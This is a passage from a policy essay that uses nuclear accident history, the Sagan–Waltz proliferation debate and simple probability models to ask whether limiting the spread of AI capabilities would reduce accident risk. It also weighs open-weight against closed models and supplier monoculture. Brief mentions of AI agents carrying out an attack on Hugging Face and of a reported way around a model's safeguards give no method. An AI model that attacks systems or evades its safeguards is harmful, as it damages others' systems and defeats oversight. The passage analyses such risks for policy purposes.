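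Engineers therefore have to rely on analysis and tests of the weapons themselves. The Nautilus Institute's *An engineering perspective on avoiding inadvertent nuclear war* suggests that the most crucial nuclear systems should be simple enough for such analysis and testing to work, but doubts that the US defence department will give up complexity. Sandia reviewed the arsenal in the mid-1970s and found that it could not predict when fires, crashes and other abnormal conditions would set off a weapon. Senior officials noted that no accidental detonation had ever occurred, and decided that doing more studies was acceptable.

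## Whether nuclear accidents support limiting the spread of AI capabilities

The bombers that crashed at Goldsboro and Thule belonged to the United States, which had more money to spend on safety than any other nuclear power. If even the US came close to disaster, it seems unwise to let many more countries have the bomb, and it is tempting to say the same about powerful AI. Spelled out, the argument needs five premises:

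1. Every organisation that holds a dangerous technology has some chance of a serious accident, however much it wants to avoid one.
2. Each new holder raises the total chance of an accident.
3. The benefits of having more holders don't make up for the extra accidents.
4. Powerful AI resembles nuclear weapons in these ways.
5. Limits on the spread of AI would work, without creating a danger as great as the one they remove.

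The conclusion would be that governments should limit how many actors hold the most capable AI systems. The history of reactors and nuclear weapons supports premise 1 well, but supports the rest of the argument much less.

### Waltz and Sagan on new nuclear states

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz rejected premise 3 for nuclear weapons. In his 1981 essay *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, he argued that their slow spread would make war less likely. Leaders have often started ordinary wars because they hoped to win and thought they could bear a defeat. A leader who attacks a nuclear state could lose whole cities, so even a small chance of retaliation is enough to deter an attack. Waltz asked whether Libya would try to destroy Israel's nuclear weapons if two of the bombs might survive and fall on Tripoli and Benghazi.

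He also expected new nuclear states to avoid accidents. They would have "every incentive" to look after their weapons, since a stray warhead could bring retaliation, and ten real weapons and ten dummies might be all they needed. The older nuclear states had also started with crude weapons, when relations between them were at their worst, and had kept control of their arsenals.

Scott Sagan replied in a later book that he and Waltz wrote together, also called *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*. He argued that Waltz had confused what sensible states should do with what real states will do, because the armed forces that run the weapons have routines and interests of their own. He also gave five reasons to expect newcomers to be less safe than the US had been:

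| Why a newcomer may be less safe | Sagan's example |
| --- | --- |
| It has less money and expertise for safety devices | A UN inspector thought a bomb of Iraq's design could go off if a rifle bullet hit it |
| Secrecy prevents full tests and public criticism | South African engineers judged that their first, untested device fell short of their safety standards |
| Its enemies are close by | The superpowers at first had hours to check a warning, but neighbours have minutes from the start |
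| Its leaders may let officers decide when to fire | In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi commanders had advance authority to launch chemical and biological weapons |
| It may have political unrest | In 1966, during the Cultural Revolution, China fired a test missile 800 kilometres across its own territory with a live nuclear warhead |

Only some of these reasons depend on a state being new to nuclear weapons. Most of them would not apply to a new nuclear state that was rich and open and had no enemies nearby, and an old nuclear state can also have unrest. The Soviet Union had been a nuclear power for four decades when it hurriedly moved warheads out of unstable regions in 1991.

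The Arms Control Wonk post *Kenneth Waltz* (2009) calls the debate between Sagan and Waltz an unfair fight, because Sagan has to be right only once and Waltz has to be right every time. Knopf (2002) makes a similar point more carefully in *Recasting the Proliferation Optimism-Pessimism Debate*, arguing that the theory that predicts more cases correctly may still be the worse guide to policy if the few cases it gets wrong are catastrophes.

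Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose two hostile countries without nuclear weapons have a 20% chance of a war that kills 100,000 people, or 20,000 deaths on average. If both get the bomb, the chance of that war falls to 2%, but they also face a 1% chance of a nuclear war that kills 10 million. Waltz's prediction of peace would be right 97% of the time, yet average deaths would rise to 102,000. If the chance of nuclear war were 0.1% instead, the average would fall to 12,000 and Waltz's policy would save lives. Whether the policy saves lives therefore depends on a small probability that nobody has been able to measure.

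Knopf also argues that nuclear weapons can make countries more cautious and more prone to disaster at the same time, so Waltz could be right about deterrence and Sagan about accidents.

### India and Pakistan

India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, which gave both sides of the debate new evidence. Sagan (2001) concluded in *The Perils of Proliferation in South Asia* that events there strongly supported his predictions.

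In 1999 India and Pakistan fought near the town of Kargil, in the disputed region of Kashmir, and more than 1,000 soldiers died. The war refuted the political scientist Devin Hagerty's claim that there is an "ironclad law" that nuclear states do not fight each other. It was weaker evidence against Waltz, who had written in 1981 that deterrence does not protect territory whose ownership is in dispute. The fighting also stayed limited. Indian troops kept to their own side of the line that divides Kashmir, and Sagan agrees that nuclear weapons made both governments more careful. But India was preparing tanks and artillery for a wider attack, while Pakistani army leaders insisted that there was no chance of a full war.

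The evidence on accidents is more mixed. Shortly before Pakistan's nuclear tests, its intelligence officers warned Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif that Indian and Israeli aircraft were about to bomb the test site. No attack came. Sagan gives three possible explanations: a stray fighter, an Israeli cargo plane carrying armoured Cadillacs for Israel's prime minister, or officers who invented the threat so that Sharif would order the tests. If the officers invented it, better radar would not have helped.

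In January 2001 India's defence secretary was inspecting a missile factory in Hyderabad when the plant manager accidentally touched the start button of a missile on display. Nobody had disconnected its circuits. The missile launched, struck and killed the official in charge of its quality control, and injured five other people. It was a conventional weapon with a range of two kilometres, so the accident is only indirect evidence about how India handles nuclear weapons.

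Sagan also found that neither India nor Pakistan had a programme to screen the people who handled its nuclear weapons. In the US, such a programme removed between 2.5% and 5% of previously approved staff each year. However, both arsenals were small and fairly simple. In peacetime India, and most likely Pakistan, kept warheads apart from the missiles and aircraft that would carry them, so a missile launched by accident would have had no nuclear warhead on it.

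These cases show that new nuclear states have accidents and false alarms, but not that they have more of them than the older powers did. Nothing on Sagan's South Asian list is as alarming as the Goldsboro accident, though secrecy may explain part of the difference. The US kept armed bombers in the air for years, and that practice probably affected its accident risk more than how long it had owned the bomb.

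### The arithmetic of holders

If each holder independently has a 1% chance of a serious accident each year, the chance that h holders all avoid one for 50 years is 0.99^(50h). The chance of at least one accident in that time is therefore 39% with one holder, 63% with two and 99% with nine.

A false alarm like NORAD's in 1979 requires a supposed attacker, so the danger depends on how many pairs of nuclear-armed states are hostile to each other. Britain and France are not such a pair, because neither would take a radar fault for an attack by the other. Two states make at most one hostile pair and nine make at most 36 (9 × 8 ÷ 2), so the danger could grow much faster than the number of states.

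The 1% figure is too high for an accidental nuclear explosion. The nine countries that now have nuclear weapons have held them for a combined total of about 500 years. If each country had a 1% chance of an accidental detonation each year, the chance of none in that time would be only 0.7%. At 0.1% a year, the chance of at least one in the next 50 years would be 10% with two nuclear-armed countries and 36% with nine. When the risk per country is this small, the total risk rises almost in proportion to the number of countries.

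The calculation also assumes that all holders are equally safe, never improve and have nothing in common. This table starts from 1% a year and changes those assumptions one at a time:

| Assumption | Accident within 50 years, two holders | Accident within 50 years, nine holders | Average number of accidents, nine holders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal, constant and independent risks | 63% | 99% | 4.5 |
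| Seven newcomers have twice the risk of the first two | 63% | Almost 100% | 8 |
| Each holder's risk halves every ten years | 32% | 83% | 1.7 |
| Each holder's risk halves every two years | 8% | 30% | 0.4 |
| Half of each holder's risk comes from a fault they all share | 53% | 92% | 4.5 |
| All of it comes from a shared fault | 39% | 39% | 4.5 |

How quickly holders learn to prevent accidents affects safety the most. Nine holders whose risk halves every two years are about as safe as two whose risk halves every ten. If countries pooled their experience, as reactor operators began to do after Three Mile Island, having more holders could speed up learning. But nuclear forces mostly keep their accidents secret, so each must learn alone.

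In the last row, adding holders does not change the chance of an accident, but any accident strikes all nine at once. Premise 2 therefore holds unless the holders share all their faults or learn quickly because there are more of them. The number of holders alone does not determine how much each new one adds to the chance of an accident.

Outsiders can help a newcomer become safer, but their help may backfire. Sagan warned that if the US gave new nuclear states better safety devices, they might decide they could safely keep large arsenals on high alert. He favoured sharing only technology that makes weapons safer without making them quicker to use.

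### Why counting holders works badly for AI

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI. The review lists large differences between the two technologies: AI is software, private companies dominate its development, inspectors would find it hard to monitor, and governments don't agree on how dangerous it is. Hatz defends the comparison anyway, partly because it is useful to learn that a nuclear policy would fail for AI. One of the reviewed works, by Stafford and colleagues, models a technology race in which spending on safety can raise the total risk by encouraging developers to deploy immature systems sooner. This is similar to Sagan's worry about safety devices.

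The difference that most affects the arithmetic is that AI models can be copied. A country that wants ten bombs has to make the material for all ten. Anyone can download and run the trained parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model, so one release can create thousands of holders in a day, and nobody can take the copies back. The supplier of a closed model can correct a fault for every customer at once, but it can also introduce one that way, as happened to the camping shop. A shop that ran its own copy of an open-weight model would have avoided the bad update, but it would also have had to find and install any later correction itself.

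The number of holders is also a poor measure of how much AI is running. If each agent has a one-in-100-million chance per year of starting a serious failure, a single firm with a million agents has a risk of about 1% a year. Ten firms with 100,000 agents each would together have the same risk. The risk depends on how many agents run, how often each one fails and how far its failure spreads.

The attack on Hugging Face is the clearest example. Nearly all the agents involved ran on a model that OpenAI never meant to release, so the attack could still have happened under a rule that allowed only OpenAI to have such a model. A rule about how companies monitor and isolate their agents might have prevented it.

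Waltz's optimism does not transfer well to AI either. He trusted new nuclear states because they could lose a city in an accident. A firm whose agents damage someone else's system may lose very little, unless the law makes it pay. Waltz also thought it fortunate that nuclear weapons spread slowly, since rapid change can be unsettling. In 1981 he counted seven nuclear states, and there are nine today. AI is spreading much faster, so even someone who agreed with Waltz about nuclear weapons would have reason to be wary.

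The nuclear comparison makes AI look more dangerous than it is in one respect. One accidental nuclear explosion could kill a huge number of people, so learning from a few such accidents is not acceptable. Most failures of AI agents so far have been small, and owners could repair the damage. Spreading AI capabilities to many holders would lead to more small failures, but it could also provide more warnings before a large one if the holders reported them.

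### Fewer suppliers, more monoculture

Limits on spread could make some accidents worse. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 came close to the performance of leading US models at a fraction of the cost. The Trump administration had been considering action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google and dozens of other companies signed a letter urging the government not to restrict open-weight AI.

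In a post of 2 August, the programmer Simon Willison quotes the letter and counts 235 signatories (Willison 2026). The letter argues that relying on a few closed models creates "a small number of single points of failure" and that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. Some signatories have a commercial interest in the outcome because they sell the chips and computing services that open models need, but the argument about single points of failure is still sound.

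Suppose every customer depends on one supplier, whose model has a 1% chance each year of a fault that puts it out of action. If there are instead five equal suppliers, each with the same 1% risk, an individual customer is no safer. The chance that at least one supplier fails rises to 4.9%, so there would be more outages in the news. But the chance that all five fail in the same year drops from 1% to one in 10 billion if the faults are independent. If a tenth of each supplier's risk comes from a fault they all share, the chance is about 0.1%, still a tenth of the risk with one supplier. Models from different companies do make many of the same mistakes, so having more suppliers reduces the risk of a total outage, but by less than it would if their faults were independent.

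The letter's argument supports having many different models, not many copies of one model. If most firms in a country downloaded Kimi K3 because it was cheap, the number of holders would rise sharply, but the variety of models might fall. A flaw in its weights would then be in all their systems, and no single supplier could correct it. If ten companies each used a separately built closed model instead, there would be fewer holders but more variety.

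CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, writes that in a near-monopoly, one AI provider could become too big to fail, which would weaken the government's power over it. It adds that in a decentralised market, the government would find it harder to control access to powerful AI, and companies would find it harder to agree on safety practices. Since no number of suppliers avoids both problems, there is a reason to limit how much critical work depends on any one supplier, however many there are.

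When many firms depend on the same few AI models, a government can also cause them all to lose access at once. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) reports that in June of that year, Amazon told the White House about a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5. The government then banned all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos, a more powerful Anthropic model. Anthropic found the rule so hard to comply with that it withdrew both models from everyone. A firm that depended on either model would have lost it as suddenly as in a technical outage.

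### How long limits could last

Premise 5 also requires that limits work, and nuclear history may make limiting AI look easier than it would be. Making a nuclear weapon still takes rare material and large factories. In a RAND study, *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, Sytsma (2026) points out that the cost of reproducing an AI capability tends to fall after it is first demonstrated, as hardware and algorithms improve. More actors then find the capability worth acquiring, so enforcement gets harder even if the policy stays the same.

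Suppose a dangerous capability costs $100 million to reproduce and the cost halves every year. After five years it costs about $3 million, and after ten about $100,000. An export control that quadrupled the cost would delay each of these points by two years. The delay could be very valuable, but only if somebody uses it. Sytsma recommends using it to build defences and to control the other things an attacker would need, which may stay scarce after the AI model no longer is.

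The gap between open and closed models gives a rough idea of how long a company has to find a fault in its closed model before open models might have it too. The Stimson Center cites an estimate by the researcher Nathan Lambert that open models trail the best closed ones by six to nine months. That was in June 2026, before Kimi K3 narrowed the gap. If a company took a year to find a fault, an open model might therefore already have it by the time the company announced it.

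The Stimson Center makes a broader case against restricted access, arguing that it concentrates power in a few companies and government agencies and draws money and attention away from repairing weak computer systems. Mythos, for example, was very good at finding security flaws, but the flaws still have to be fixed. Stimson concedes that a temporary restriction may have been right for the first model of this kind, which is compatible with RAND's advice to gain time and use it to strengthen defences. RAND and Stimson differ mainly over whether governments would use the time, and Stimson cites a proposed $700 million cut to the US cybersecurity agency's budget as a reason for doubt.

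Anthropic's handling of Mythos is an example of a temporary restriction. In April 2026 it gave the model only to a fixed group of companies that run critical infrastructure, so they could find and repair their own weaknesses first. In June it released Fable 5 to the public, which used the same underlying model but passed questions on risky subjects, such as biology and hacking, to an older, weaker one.

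This kind of tiered release mainly addresses misuse, but it can also catch accidents, for the same reason that CrowdStrike now sends updates in stages. Developers of open-weight models can do part of this by giving the model to selected testers first, but they can't stage the release any further once they publish the weights.

### Accidents, misuse and rivalry

Accidents are not the main worry of most people who want to limit the spread of AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, make one of the fullest cases for nonproliferation, and they focus on terrorists and small hostile states. They argue that the threat of sabotage can deter a large power from a reckless AI project, but that terrorists are less predictable, so governments have to keep dangerous capabilities from them altogether.

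Hendrycks and colleagues propose limiting the spread of AI capabilities by treating advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence that names each buyer, and inspectors would check that the chips were still at their recorded locations. Companies would also protect their models' weights from theft and train the models to refuse dangerous requests. Controlling chips is sensible because they are physical objects that few companies can make, and because the amount of computing used to train a model strongly predicts its ability. But running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one, so chip controls do much less to limit the use of models whose weights are already public.

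Their case for limiting the spread of AI capabilities depends on what people would do on purpose, so it would be just as strong if no reactor had ever melted down and no bomber had ever crashed. They credit export controls with helping to keep catastrophes from nuclear, chemical and biological weapons rare. That record is evidence about attacks, not about how safely those who already have the weapons handle them.

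Dario Amodei's position is also based on concern about deliberate harm. Two days after the coalition's letter, he wrote in a post for Anthropic that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and that models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good". The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance* reports that he opposes a US ban on the use of Chinese models because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses", so a ban would mostly stop people who had no intention of attacking anyone.

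The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei says the company has never called for banning open-weight* (2026) lists the policies Amodei supports instead of a ban: keeping chips from authoritarian governments, stopping companies from copying models on a large scale by training on their output, and requiring safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. The chip controls and the action against copying address rivalry and misuse. Only the tests would do much about accidents, and they would apply no matter how many developers there were.

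The record of accidents therefore supports some of the proposed measures much better than others:

| Measure | Main purpose | What the accident record adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Controls on chip exports | To hold back rivals and terrorists | Little |
| Protection of closed models from theft | To prevent misuse | Some support, since a thief might run the model without its owner's safeguards |
| A ban on open-weight models | To prevent misuse | Weak support, because it could leave more firms dependent on the same few models |
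| Release in stages | To prevent misuse and accidents | Good support from ordinary software |
| Safety tests for all capable models | To prevent misuse and accidents | Good support, if the tests cover groups of agents as well as single ones |
| Limits on how each holder runs its systems | To prevent accidents | The best support |

Someone who fears that terrorists will use AI to make a biological weapon can reasonably favour strict limits on spread despite the weak entries in the last column, but that reason does not come from the nuclear accidents. Anyone who cites the accidents as the reason for limits should be at least as worried about the companies that already have the most powerful models, since those companies run the most capable agents in the largest numbers.

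Sagan supported limits on the number of nuclear states, but his advice on safety was mostly about how countries run the weapons they have. He wanted the US and Russia to become more like some of the newer nuclear states, with very small arsenals and warheads kept under civilian control and stored away from missiles. An AI company could follow the same principle by separating what its agents are able to do from what they have permission to do. An agent that is good at breaking into computers would then have no internet access until a person granted it for a particular task. That would make an accident less likely however many competitors the company had.
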